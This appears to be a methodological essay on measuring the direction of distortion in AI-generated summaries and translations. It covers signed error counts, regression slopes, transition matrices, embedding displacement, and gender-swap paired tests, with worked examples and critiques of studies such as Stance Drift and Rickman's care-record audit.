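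Because the detector learns from clinicians' summaries, it has something like a human baseline for what to include. It flags an omission only when clinicians would probably have kept the information. But it also learns to repeat their oversights. If clinicians seldom mention dizziness in their summaries, the detector will treat it as unimportant.

Its labels are also too coarse for some distortions. A sentence counts as covered even if the summary reflects it only indirectly and omits a value or date from it. In the drug report, OmitEHR might therefore flag the missing side effect, but a summary without "may" or "some older" would probably pass.

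### How a total loses direction

If an annotator finds every error A and B made and deducts five points for each, both summarizers score −50, although only B tends to overstate certainty.

The direction is easy to keep. If $w_i$ is the weight of error *i*, and $d_i$ is +1 when the error raises certainty, −1 when it lowers it and 0 when it does neither, the two sums are

$$\text{total}=-\sum_i w_i\qquad\qquad\text{net direction}=\sum_i d_i\,w_i$$

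A's net direction is 0 and B's is +50. Certainty, scope and stance need separate sums, because in a combined sum a rise in one could cancel a fall in another.

Published evaluations often count errors in opposite directions together. *Hy-MT3* reports that 21.2% of an older model's translations contained "omissions or additions", and that the new model cut this share by 74%. That is a large improvement, but the combined category doesn't show whether the remaining errors are mostly omissions or mostly additions.

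A test designed to find bias can also combine opposite distortions into one count. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* used lists of words associated with gender, religion and other sensitive subjects, and flagged a word if it appeared in the machine translation or the human reference but not both. A translation that inserts a religious term and one that removes it add to the same count. The researchers found 798 cases of cultural bias this way, but the models could have been exaggerating cultural differences, erasing them, or doing some of each. Counting insertions and removals separately would have shown which, with no extra work.

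A metric that gives positive and negative scores can still miss the direction of a distortion. *PEAR*, by Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post, presents a metric that compares two translations of the same source, and the sign of the score shows which translation is better. If one translation overstates a finding and the other understates it equally badly, the score should be near zero, even though the translations distort the source in opposite directions.

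### Recording the direction of each error

Faithfulness checks are still useful for detecting distortion despite these limits. They already do most of the laborious work of finding where a translation or summary departs from its source. An auditor can then label which way each error shifts the meaning and count the labels across many documents.

Some error labels already record the direction of a distortion. The full MQM list distinguishes overtranslation, which is more specific than the source, from undertranslation, which is less specific. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of how training affects summaries, gives its judge model a "hedging" label for claims that are present but weaker than in the source. An ordinary entailment test does not flag this change. An audit also needs a label for claims that have become stronger, or every model will appear to lean toward caution.

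Entailment classifiers can supply a rough direction too, if the auditor runs them both ways on each pair of matching claims:

| Source entails version | Version entails source | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | none |
| yes | no | the version is weaker or vaguer |
| no | yes | the version is stronger or more specific |
| no | no | the version makes a different claim |

"The drug reduces symptoms" entails "the drug may reduce symptoms" but not vice versa, so the first version of the drug report falls in the third row. A summary that added a "may" would fall in the second row. The method does not separate certainty from scope, so a person or a model still has to label the effect. It also works only on pairs of claims, so omissions have to be handled separately. A coder can record whether each missing claim would have made the drug look better or worse.

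The main danger is a detector that finds errors in one direction more easily than in the other. Suppose a model strengthens 50 claims and weakens 50, and the detector finds 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. It will report 45 strengthened claims and 25 weakened ones, so a balanced model will seem to strengthen claims more often than it weakens them. Automated labels sometimes err in one direction. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that false alarms were strongly one-sided when benchmarks used agreement with a reference as a stand-in for factual correctness.

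An auditor can measure the imbalance by planting equal numbers of known errors in each direction in accurate versions and counting how many of each the detector finds. *INVAR-Agri* describes systems that already train on planted errors in numbers, names and negations, and the same technique would work for "may" and "some". If there are no false alarms, dividing the audit's error count for each direction by the detection rate for that direction corrects the result. Here 45 divided by 0.9 and 25 divided by 0.5 both give 50, so the corrected counts no longer show a tendency in either direction.

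## Measuring the direction of change

Labels such as "stronger" and "weaker" show the direction of each change but not its size or whether a model treats mild and extreme texts alike. Researchers measure both by scoring an attribute before and after translation or summarization, counting how many texts change category, or tracking how far texts move in an embedding space.

### Scoring one attribute

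Suppose an auditor scores five complaint letters for hostility, from 0 to 10, then scores summaries of them by two models, P and Q.

| Letter | Source | P's summary | Q's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mean shift is zero for both models. But P's errors scatter, while Q made the mild letters harsher and the harsh letters milder. Fitting a straight line to the scores reveals the difference:

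$$\text{version} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{source}$$

If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the scores of source and version *i*, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are their means, the best-fitting line has

$$\beta=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\qquad\qquad \alpha=\bar y-\beta\bar x$$

For Q the top of the fraction is 20 and the bottom is 40, so β is 0.5 and α is 2.5. For P both are 40, so β is 1 and α is 0. A β below 1 indicates flattening. In that case β estimates *k*, the fraction of the original distance from the middle that survives, and the middle is α/(1 − β), which is 5 for Q. If β is 1 and α is not zero, the model shifts every text by the same amount, α. A β above 1 means the model exaggerates differences between texts.

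The same line shows why a mean shift can mislead:

$$\text{mean shift}=\alpha-(1-\beta)\,\bar x$$

If Q summarizes letters that average 8 for hostility, its mean shift is −1.5 and it appears to soften hostility, but if the letters average 2, its mean shift is +1.5 and it appears to inflame it. Two auditors could therefore report opposite tendencies for the same model because they chose different letters. Auditors can avoid this by including sources from the whole range and reporting β along with the mean shift. They also need the β of human summarizers for comparison, and an estimate of the random error in the source scores, because that error lowers β even when a model flattens nothing.

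Many studies compare the spread of scores instead of fitting a line. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) uses Levene's test, which checks whether two sets of scores are equally spread out, to compare the complexity of texts before and after rewriting. Van Nuenen applied the same test to 58 features of style in his rewritten stories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced the variance of 45 of them, with a median reduction of 26%. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) argues that such narrowing results naturally from limited model capacity and from training for accurate prediction.

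Spread is related to β but is not the same thing:

$$\text{Var(version)}=\beta^2\,\text{Var(source)}+\text{Var(error)}$$

Q's summaries have a quarter of the variance of their sources, because 0.5 squared is 0.25. If Q also made large random errors, the variance could return to its original level, and a test of spread would miss the flattening. The test also can't show whether texts moved inward from both sides. Van Nuenen suggests that this happened with contractions, which fell in transcribed speech and, he writes, rose slightly in written recollections that were already formal. But his effect size for the recollections is −0.11, a small fall, so the evidence for movement from both sides is weak. A line fitted to the individual stories would show whether it occurred.

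The unit of measurement can reverse the apparent direction of a change. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, expresses each change in sentiment as a percentage of the original text's sentiment. For Llama 3.1, the mean change was +629% and the median was −15%, while the average sentiment of the texts fell slightly, from 13.2% to 11.4%. *CLEAR* attributes this pattern to positive changes that were rare but strong. Dividing by the original score would also produce it, because a nearly neutral text has a score close to zero, so even a small change is a very large percentage of that score. Subtracting the original score from the new one avoids this problem.

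The measured direction of change can also depend on the scoring tool. Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026), in *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, had two small systems translate a million tokens of Italian science fiction into English. Both systems changed the emotional content by more than chance would explain, but the direction of the shift depended on how the researchers represented emotion. This problem is worse for translation than for summarizing because the source and the translation need scorers for different languages. If equivalent text scores as slightly calmer in Italian than in English, even a perfect translation will appear less calm than its source.

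### Counting moves between categories

Some attributes come in categories, such as opposing, neutral and supportive. An auditor can classify each source and version and arrange the results in a transition matrix, with a row for each category of source and a column for each category of version. If $n_{ij}$ texts move from category *i* to category *j*, each entry is

$$T_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_j n_{ij}}$$

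so every row adds up to 100%. Here is an invented matrix for summaries of 100 newspaper editorials about a new tax:

| Source | Summary opposes | Summary neutral | Summary supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 that oppose it | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 60 that are neutral | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 20 that support it | 0% | 40% | 60% |

If opposing counts as −1 and supporting as +1, the mean shift is zero, but the matrix shows that two fifths of the opinionated editorials lost their opinion. Similarly, in the audit of browser summaries by Xia and colleagues, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones became more neutral when summarized.

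The diagonal entries, from top left to bottom right, are the shares of editorials that stayed in their category. Their average is (60 + 90 + 60)/3, or 70%. The share of all 100 editorials that stayed in their category is higher, 78%, because most were originally neutral. The 70% average gives each category equal weight, so a model can't get a high score by doing well only on the most common kind of text.

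### The Stance Drift study

Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, used a transition matrix to test whether an opinion survives when one person writes with a model's help and another person reads with a model's help. They took 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and five stances: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree and disagree strongly. Each trial had two steps:

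1. A model received a proposition and a stance and wrote an argument of at most 100 words to match. The instructions forbade it to name the stance.
2. The same model, with no record of the first step, read the proposition and the argument and chose which of the five stances the argument took.

The researchers ran 100 trials for every combination of proposition and stance. Their main measure, the stance preservation rate (SPR), is the average of the diagonal over all the propositions:

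$$\text{SPR}=\frac{1}{112}\sum_{p=1}^{112}\;\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}T^{(p)}_{ii}$$

Perfect preservation gives a score of 1, and random guessing gives 0.2. None of the nine models reached 0.7 with the standard instructions. GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 0.686, and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest, at 0.438. GPT-5.4 scored 0.593.

The researchers then tried to raise GPT-5.4's score by telling it to check its argument and its choice of stance against each other, and to revise either if they didn't match. This raised the SPR only to 0.613. Asking the model to make the check as an impartial third party raised the SPR to 0.637, and also giving it a medium amount of reasoning before it answered raised the SPR to 0.775. The researchers did not test reasoning without the checks, so reasoning alone may have raised the score as much.

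| Starting stance | Preserved, standard instructions | Preserved, third-party check and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | 96.1% |
| Agree | 14.7% | 72.2% |
| Neutral | 70.3% | 60.7% |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 66.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | 91.8% |
| Average (SPR) | 59.3% | 77.5% |

GPT-5.4 almost always preserved the strong stances and rarely preserved the moderate ones. Liu and colleagues sort the failures into five patterns. The figures below are shares of all outcomes, with the five starting stances weighted equally.

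| Pattern | What happens | Standard instructions | Third-party check and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization | a moderate stance becomes strong | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Deviation from neutrality | neutral becomes a stance for or against | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| Flipping | agreement becomes disagreement, or the reverse | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Moderation | a strong stance becomes moderate | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Moderation to neutral | a stance for or against becomes neutral | 0.0% | 0.1% |

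Only two of the five stances can polarize, so polarization could reach at most 40%, and GPT-5.4 came close to that limit. Polarization was more common than moderation in all nine models. It was the most common pattern in seven of them, while flipping was the most common in GPT-3.5-turbo and the small model gemma-3n-E4B. The researchers noticed that flips often occurred with propositions containing words like "ban", where disagreeing requires a double negative.

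Polarization, the opposite of flattening, strengthens both agreement and disagreement, so the shifts also cancel in an average. A fitted line would show it only weakly. With the stances numbered from −2 to +2, GPT-5.4's results under the standard instructions imply a slope β of about 1.13, which looks like mild exaggeration, even though more than three quarters of the moderate arguments came out as strong ones. The slope is this low because the line averages moderate stances with strong ones, which could not become any stronger on this scale. The matrix shows moderate and strong stances separately.

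### Can an argument show moderate agreement?

These results might reflect the task more than any distortion. "Agree" and "agree strongly" describe how firmly a person holds a view, while an argument mostly gives reasons, and someone who mildly favours a fuel tax may give the same reasons as someone who strongly favours it. If 100 words of argument can't convey the difference, a low score for the moderate stances shows only that the scale is too fine.

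Some of the models' results count against this explanation. Llama-4-Maverick preserved "agree" 67% of the time and "disagree" 64% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did about as well when it could reason, so the arguments must have contained some sign of how strong the stance was. But the same model wrote and read each argument, so the sign could have been a habit of phrasing that a human reader would not notice.

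Liu and colleagues tested human readers on one proposition, "The use of AI should be abandoned". Nine people each read 100 arguments by GPT-5.4, 20 for each starting stance, and chose the stance they thought each one expressed. The researchers took the most common answer as the human reading and compared it with the intended stance and GPT-5.4's reading.

| Starting stance | Arguments people read differently from the intended stance | Arguments GPT-5.4 read differently from people |
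|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Agree | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Neutral | 5 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Disagree | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Disagree strongly | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

People recognized all 20 of the "disagree" arguments as moderate, but GPT-5.4 read all 20 as "disagree strongly". The arguments on this proposition therefore did convey moderate disagreement, and the model misread their strength. The error in the "agree" arguments occurred during writing. When asked to agree that AI should be abandoned, GPT-5.4 wrote arguments against abandoning it. One of them begins "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully."

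The comparison favours the human readers because each person read all 100 arguments, mild and fierce ones mixed together, and could judge them against one another, while GPT-5.4 read each argument alone. A person who saw only one mild argument might also have called it strong disagreement. Individual annotators agreed with the most common human answer 74% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4, but each annotator's own vote helped determine that answer. The study also had no human writers, so it can't show how well people would preserve a moderate stance from start to finish.

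The matrix in *Stance Drift* starts from a label, so any misreading of the argument counts as drift. An auditor using the matrix for translations or summaries has a source text and can give it to the same reader as the translation or summary, so that a misreading that affects both texts equally cancels out. But a judge model that reads every moderate opinion as a strong one would put both "I think the tax is unwise" and "the tax is a disgrace" in the top category. If a summary turned the first sentence into the second, its ratings would show no change. An auditor can also multiply the matrix by itself to predict the effect of repeated rewriting, provided that each round behaves like the first.

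### Displacement in an embedding space

Scores and categories can only detect changes in an attribute that somebody thought to measure. Embeddings don't have this restriction. They place each text at a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. If $e(\cdot)$ is the embedding of a text, the displacement of version *i* is an arrow from its source:

$$\mathbf d_i=e(\text{version}_i)-e(\text{source}_i)$$

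The length of the arrow is the size of the change. To find out whether *n* arrows point the same way, an auditor can lay them end to end and compare the distance from start to finish with the total length of the arrows:

$$R=\frac{\left\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf d_i\right\rVert}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\mathbf d_i\rVert}$$

*R* is 1 if all the arrows point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they cancel completely. Here is an invented example with three essays and only two dimensions:

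| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Mean length | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's revision | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.33 |
| Model's revision | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (5, 0) | 5 | 0.93 |

The model's arrows add up to (12, 7), which has a length of 13.9. Dividing that by 15 gives 0.93. The model changed the essays five times as much as their authors did, and much more uniformly.

Abdulhai and colleagues found that models' revisions of 86 student essays on self-driving cars went further than the students' own revisions, and in a common direction. In a general revision, gpt-5-mini moved the essays furthest, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash and then Claude Haiku. The pattern appeared with two embedding models.

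The researchers gave the models five instructions, each with and without the expert's comments:

| Name of the task | Instruction |
|---|---|
| General | revise the essay |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count" |
| Grammar | revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | write the rest of the essay from its first paragraph |
| Expansion | add detail and depth |

The "minimal" instruction asks for a rewrite and limits only the length, so the large changes that followed, including the loss of many pronouns, are poor evidence that models rewrite heavily when a user wants a light edit. The grammar instruction is a closer test of that. It moved the essays by about 0.01 to 0.05, depending on the embedding model and on whether the expert's comments were included, compared with roughly 0.2 to 0.35 for the "minimal" task. The students made general revisions in response to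 comments, so their revisions are a fair baseline only for the models' general revisions with the same comments.

The pictures may exaggerate how parallel the arrows are. To draw them, the researchers used principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which a set of points varies most. If the set included the models' revisions, one of those directions would probably be the one that separates the revisions from the students' drafts, and the arrows would look more parallel than they are in the full space. Calculating *R* from the full embeddings would avoid this.

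### Meaning or style

Abdulhai and colleagues treat displacement as a change in meaning. Van Nuenen used the same embedding model, MiniLM-L6-v2, but took his results as confirmation that the language models had mainly changed the stories' style and kept their content. The average cosine similarity to the original stories was 0.90 for GPT-5.4's rewrites and about 0.85 for those by the other two models.

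Both readings describe the same kind of measurement. For embeddings of length 1, the distance between two points follows directly from their cosine similarity:

$$\text{distance}=\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$$

A similarity of 0.85 is therefore a distance of 0.55. Whether that is large depends on the comparison. Van Nuenen compared his rewrites with randomly paired texts, which had a similarity of 0.22, while Abdulhai and colleagues compared theirs with an author's light revision. Almost any rewrite looks faithful next to random pairs and drastic next to a light revision.

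Neither comparison separates meaning from style because, as *Focus On Facts* (2026) notes, models of semantic similarity encode both in the same embedding. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compared small edits that reversed a sentence's meaning with faithful restatements in new words. The reversals shared about 72% of their vocabulary with the original, and the restatements about 6%. In all 180 comparisons, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did.

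When the researchers then controlled for the amount of rewording, the result was the opposite: reversals moved the embedding more than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons. Embeddings therefore do reflect meaning, but a large change in wording can obscure it. The comparison with student essays lacks this control, and the models replaced many more words than the students did, so some of the extra displacement must come from rewording alone. A fairer baseline would be faithful paraphrases by people who changed about as many words as the models.

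A small displacement doesn't guarantee fidelity either. The grammar edits barely moved the essays, but one of them, made by Claude Haiku, reversed a student's comparison of perks and cons.

The arrows' common direction is stronger evidence of systematic change than their length, because random rewording would point them in different directions. But a shared preference for formal prose would align them just as well as a shared opinion about self-driving cars. All 86 essays were on one topic, so the direction might differ for other topics.

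### What the other measures add

The direction of a shift in an embedding space doesn't show what changed in the text, so Abdulhai and colleagues also used several other measures. One, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares how often each word occurs in the draft and in the revision. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and rises as they diverge. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476, and many of gpt-5-mini's exceeded 0.7. Under the "minimal" instruction with the expert's comments, the three models averaged 0.57 to 0.62, which again suggests that they responded to it as they would to a request to rewrite.

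Counts of parts of speech in the general revisions show that adjectives rose by 57 to 90%, while pronouns and determiners (words like "the" and "this") fell. A separate analysis found more analytical language and fewer arguments from personal experience. These results suggest that much of the common direction is a move toward impersonal, academic prose.

The models used more emotional words of both kinds: 37 to 54% more positive words than the drafts and 24 to 38% more negative ones. The students changed each category by less than 5%. Subtracting negative words from positive ones would have hidden most of the models' increase. Part of that increase may occur only because cutting pronouns and determiners raises the share of every other kind of word. Word lists also ignore context, so "accident" may count as negative even in a sentence saying that accidents will fall.

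None of these measures shows how often the models changed an essay's conclusion. The researchers support the claim that they did so with examples from the revised essays and with the separate experiment in which people wrote about money and happiness. A more direct test would have been to classify the 86 drafts and their revisions as for, against or neutral on self-driving cars, and count the changes between positions in a transition matrix. The students' revisions would have provided the baseline.

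### Choosing a method

| Method | What the auditor must choose first | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute scores | an attribute, a scale and a scorer | the average shift, and flattening | changes in any other attribute |
| Transition matrix | a set of categories and a classifier | which kinds of text change, and into what | changes within a category |
| Embedding displacement | an embedding model and texts for comparison | shared changes that nobody predicted | what the changes mean |

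Choosing an attribute in advance makes a result easy to interpret but limits what it can reveal. Van Nuenen found that three models moved all 13 features in the same direction. He had selected the features from earlier research on style, so he describes the agreement as shared behaviour within that selection "rather than an open-ended discovery". A transition matrix is similarly limited by its categories. If the only categories are "for" and "against", a summary that turns a furious opponent into a reluctant one will count as unchanged. A matrix also needs more data, since five categories produce 25 cells and some will rarely occur.

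Embeddings are therefore most useful at the start of an audit, when nobody knows what to look for. An auditor can find the versions that moved furthest in the common direction, read them beside their sources, and guess what they share. The auditor can then turn that guess into an attribute or a set of categories and test it on different sources. The student essays, for example, suggest that models remove the writer's presence from the text. In Van Nuenen's 300 stories, rewritten by newer models, the density of first-person pronouns also fell, but only by about 9%, a much smaller effect than in the essays.

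## Changing one detail of the source to test for unequal treatment

If a model's average shift differs between texts about women and texts about men, the cause may be some other difference between the texts. A paired test removes these other differences. The auditor makes two copies of a source that differ in only one detail, such as a person's gender or a party's name, has the model summarize or translate each copy many times, and compares the results.

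### Why the sources have to match

*LLMs Do Not See Age* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2025) compared texts that differed naturally. It used 44 systematic reviews, each pooling the findings of many studies on children, adults or older adults. Three models summarized the abstracts of the studies behind each review. The researchers then counted how many of the published review's age descriptions, such as "older adults", also appeared in the summary.

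| Model | Children | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 84% | 81% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 97% | 78% | 98% |
| Longformer | 91% | 45% | 95% |

All three models kept the smallest share for adults, but the patients' age may not be the reason. Researchers who study adults may mention age less often, which would leave the models less to copy. The reviews also covered different medical topics, and there were only 14 or 15 for each age group. The significance tests compared the models within each age group but didn't compare the groups. Aghaebe and colleagues wanted to use real clinical evidence, so they considered altering the studies impractical. Comparisons of left-leaning and right-leaning news articles have the same weakness, because the articles may differ in more than their political leaning.

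Matched copies solve the problem by cancellation. Let $F_i$ and $M_i$ be the female and male copies of source *i*, and let $V(\cdot)$ stand for the versions a model makes from a copy, with their scores averaged. Unequal treatment is then:

$$U=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(a(V(F_i))-a(F_i)\big)-\big(a(V(M_i))-a(M_i)\big)\Big]$$

If the scorer gives both copies of the source the same score, $a(F_i)$ and $a(M_i)$ cancel:

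$$U=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a(V(F_i))-a(V(M_i))\big]$$

Both versions of the source have the same topic, length and tone, so any difference between the outputs must come from the swapped detail or the model's random variation. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, which uses matched pairs to study psychiatric diagnoses, points out that nobody can observe the same human patient with a different gender, but a model can be given a description of each version. The test shows that the change caused the difference, but not why the model responded to it.

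A paired test can detect unequal treatment without a human baseline, because it compares the model's outputs for the two versions of the source with each other. But a model that omits a chest infection from both summaries will pass, so the test can't replace a comparison with the source.

### Rickman's study of care records

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) reports the most detailed paired test of summaries. It used social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, written between 2010 and 2020 for a London local authority. Rickman kept descriptions of 200 to 500 words and removed any that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Llama 3 corrected each text's spelling and punctuation, then wrote a copy with the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman discarded pairs if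 their sentence counts differed, or if their word counts differed after excluding gendered words. This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women.

Four models summarized both copies at six maximum lengths. Two of the models, Meta's BART and Google's T5, date from 2019, and the other two, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, from 2024. The total was 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (The London School of Economics, where Rickman works, gives the figure as 29,616 pairs in its press release, LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025).)

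Rickman compared the summaries' sentiment, the number of terms they used on four themes, and the frequency of individual words. Before scoring sentiment, Rickman tested three automatic scorers on the unsummarized pairs. Rickman dropped one because it gave different scores to texts that were identical except for gender, which would have made a fair model look biased. The remaining two were Regard, designed to detect prejudice, and SiEBERT, a general sentiment classifier.

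In the table, sentiment is the women's average minus the men's on a scale from 0 to 1. The theme rows give the number of terms in women's summaries, then in men's. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Measure | BART | T5 | Gemma | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (Regard) | −0.004 | −0.005* | +0.007* | −0.002 |
| Sentiment (SiEBERT) | +0.009* | −0.010* | +0.042* | −0.006 |
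| Physical health | 6,735 / 6,734 | 5,568 / 5,640 | 14,391 / 15,065* | 13,696 / 13,618 |
| Mental health | 1,608 / 1,704 | 1,426 / 1,379 | 3,351 / 3,623* | 2,930 / 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 742 / 753 | 728 / 716 | 1,832 / 2,014* | 1,854 / 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 6,323 / 6,684* | 6,232 / 6,470 | 22,143 / 22,153 | 14,958 / 14,767 |
| Words used significantly more for one gender | 21 | 2 | 34 | 0 |

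Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. Gemma differed most, using 5% more terms for physical health and 8% more for mental health when the person was a man. Its summaries of men also received more negative sentiment scores, probably because the scorers count mentions of illness as negative. The sentiment results are the weakest evidence, since the two scorers were barely correlated (0.09) and gave opposite results for BART.

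Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, "complex" 167 and 105 times, and "disabled" 18 times and once. In one pair of summaries made from the same record, the man "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman's summary reads, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care."

To find out whether Gemma was inventing illnesses for men or leaving them out for women, Rickman checked all the summaries for 54 medical terms, looking for cases where a term appeared in a summary but not in its source. He found only 18 across the four models. So nearly all the extra diagnoses in the men's summaries were real, and the women's summaries had left them out.

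Some words don't fit the conclusion that Gemma played down women's needs. "Able" was also more common for men (848 uses to 689), as was "happy". The most frequent of the 34 words was "text", with 5,042 uses for women and 2,726 for men, because Gemma often began a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes". Under a length limit, that opening leaves less room for diagnoses, which may explain part of the gap in health terms, though a social worker would still learn less about the woman's health.

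Rickman repeated the test on about 400 synthetic case notes and again found significant differences for Gemma and none for Llama 3. Nobody seems to have published a replication with newer models. LSE reports that more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but that it is unclear which models they use. The study can't show whether those models share Gemma's tendency, and the difference between Gemma and Llama 3 suggests that each one needs its own test.

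### Summaries and decisions

A model can treat people unequally when it makes a decision and still summarize their cases evenly. Huijzer and Chen tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on both tasks, in English and Dutch. They used 70 short texts, each giving arguments for and against a request, such as a loan or visa application. They varied the applicant's age, gender and background, either stating the gender and background or implying them with a name.

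The models had to answer yes or no for the decisions. When the texts stated the applicant's gender and background, both models tended to favour women, younger people and African-Americans. The largest gap was in GPT-4o's Dutch answers, where the probability of a yes was 19.5 percentage points higher for African-American applicants than for European-American ones. That figure covers only the ten requests whose average probability of a yes was between 5% and 95%. Across all 70 requests, the gap was 3.7 points.

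To test the summaries, Huijzer and Chen masked the words that revealed who the applicant was and asked the model to decide again from the masked summary. If the summary had presented some applicants' cases more favourably, the decisions would have differed. They made 64 such comparisons and found one significant difference, which concerned age in GPT-3.5's English summaries. About three should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so this is hardly evidence of bias.

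The result doesn't contradict Rickman's. The models were different, and texts averaging 120 words leave a summarizer less to select from. Huijzer and Chen also measured whether the summaries changed a decision, and small differences in wording may not change one.

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) extended substitution to hundreds of names, but measured only classifications, not summaries. Each test sentence has a blank for a name and enough evidence to determine the correct label whichever name fills it. For example, "Financial disclosures revealed that X maintained undisclosed business ties" indicates a conflict of interest for any politician. The researchers filled the blanks with the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries, and collected about 1.9 billion results from 16 models.

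For each name *e* and sentence *s*, they calculated how favourable the model's label was, $q(e,s)$, weighting each possible label by its probability. They then compared the name with all the others in the same sentence:

$$\delta(e,s)=\frac{q(e,s)-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation over all the names. A name's bias score is its average δ over many sentences. Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Politicians from the left and centre averaged +0.040, and those from the right and far right −0.052.

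Dividing by $\sigma_s$ makes different sentences comparable but hides the size of the effect. If a model's answers hardly vary from one name to another, a tiny change in probability can produce a large score. The scores also depend on phrasing and, as Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge, can't separate prejudice from knowledge of the world. The researchers advise against applying their results directly to text that models write. But auditors of summaries could borrow the design, because they need to compare many party names to see whether a model treats one party as an exception.

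### Control swaps

Two summaries of the same text will usually differ, so some difference within a pair does not prove unequal treatment. To measure how much difference to expect, the auditor makes a control swap, changing a detail that should not matter, such as replacing one woman's name with another's. The auditor then checks whether the gender swap has a larger or more one-sided effect than the control swap.

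*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) applied this test to a judgment rather than a summary. Five models rated how urgently emergency patients needed care, based on 9,346 pairs of descriptions that differed in the patient's gender and first name. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3.1. Its last column is the number of changes that made women's cases less urgent divided by the number that made men's cases less urgent, so 1 means an even split.

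| Change to the description | Ratings that differed | Lean against women |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and name | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only, same gender and race | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Name, age and gender removed from both copies | 11.9% | 1.00 |

Young and Matthews had decided in advance to attribute differences in up to 5% of pairs to random variation. By that rule, 12.0% indicates sensitivity to gender. But ratings also differed in 11.9% of pairs after the name, age and gender were removed, which should have made the two copies identical. Random variation could therefore explain nearly all of the 12.0%. It would not explain why, when gender and name were swapped, the woman received the less urgent rating in about 8% of pairs and the man in about 4%, while the controls split evenly.

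Controls have to run on the same system as the main test. For Gemini-3-Flash, changing only the name altered 18.5% of the ratings, while changing both gender and name altered 11.7%. Young and Matthews ran the two tests through different providers, which may explain this odd result.

Rickman's study had no control swap, but Llama 3 partly served as one. Its summaries of the same pairs showed no gap on the same word lists, so the texts and lists alone don't explain Gemma's results.

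### Problems with the swap itself

Simple find-and-replace is unreliable for swapping gender because "her" sometimes corresponds to "him" and sometimes to "his". *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), another study of medical urgency, used a language model to make the swap, with instructions to leave all other medical content as written. The model may still change something else, and Rickman's check on word counts would miss a synonym substitution. A safer check is to compare the two copies word by word and reject any pair with a difference that isn't about gender.

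A swapped copy may also read less naturally than the original. Suppose a summary's score changes by *g* when the source is about a woman rather than a man, and by *u* when the source is a swapped copy. The gap between women's and men's scores is then *g* − *u* if the original was about a woman and *g* + *u* if it was about a man. Weighting the two groups of originals equally cancels *u*. Rickman's sample has 361 originals in one group and 256 in the other, so about a sixth of *u* would remain without that weighting.

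Some swaps change facts that matter. Young and Matthews excluded 22 cases, such as pregnancies and prostate complaints, and Rickman also left out records that mentioned domestic violence. These exclusions are sensible, but they mean the test doesn't cover some cases where gender may matter most. Party names are even harder to swap. If an auditor changes a report so that a green party campaigns for a coal mine, the model may react to the oddity rather than the party. Elbouanani and colleagues avoid this by using sentences without facts specific to any name, but these sentences are less like real documents.

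### From wording to consequences

Rickman did not test whether Gemma's summaries would lead social workers to provide less care. To test this, an auditor could give each social worker one summary from a pair, chosen at random, and compare how much care they recommend. The auditor would need to mask the gendered words in both summaries, as in Huijzer and Chen's test, because otherwise the social workers' own attitudes to men and women could cause a difference.

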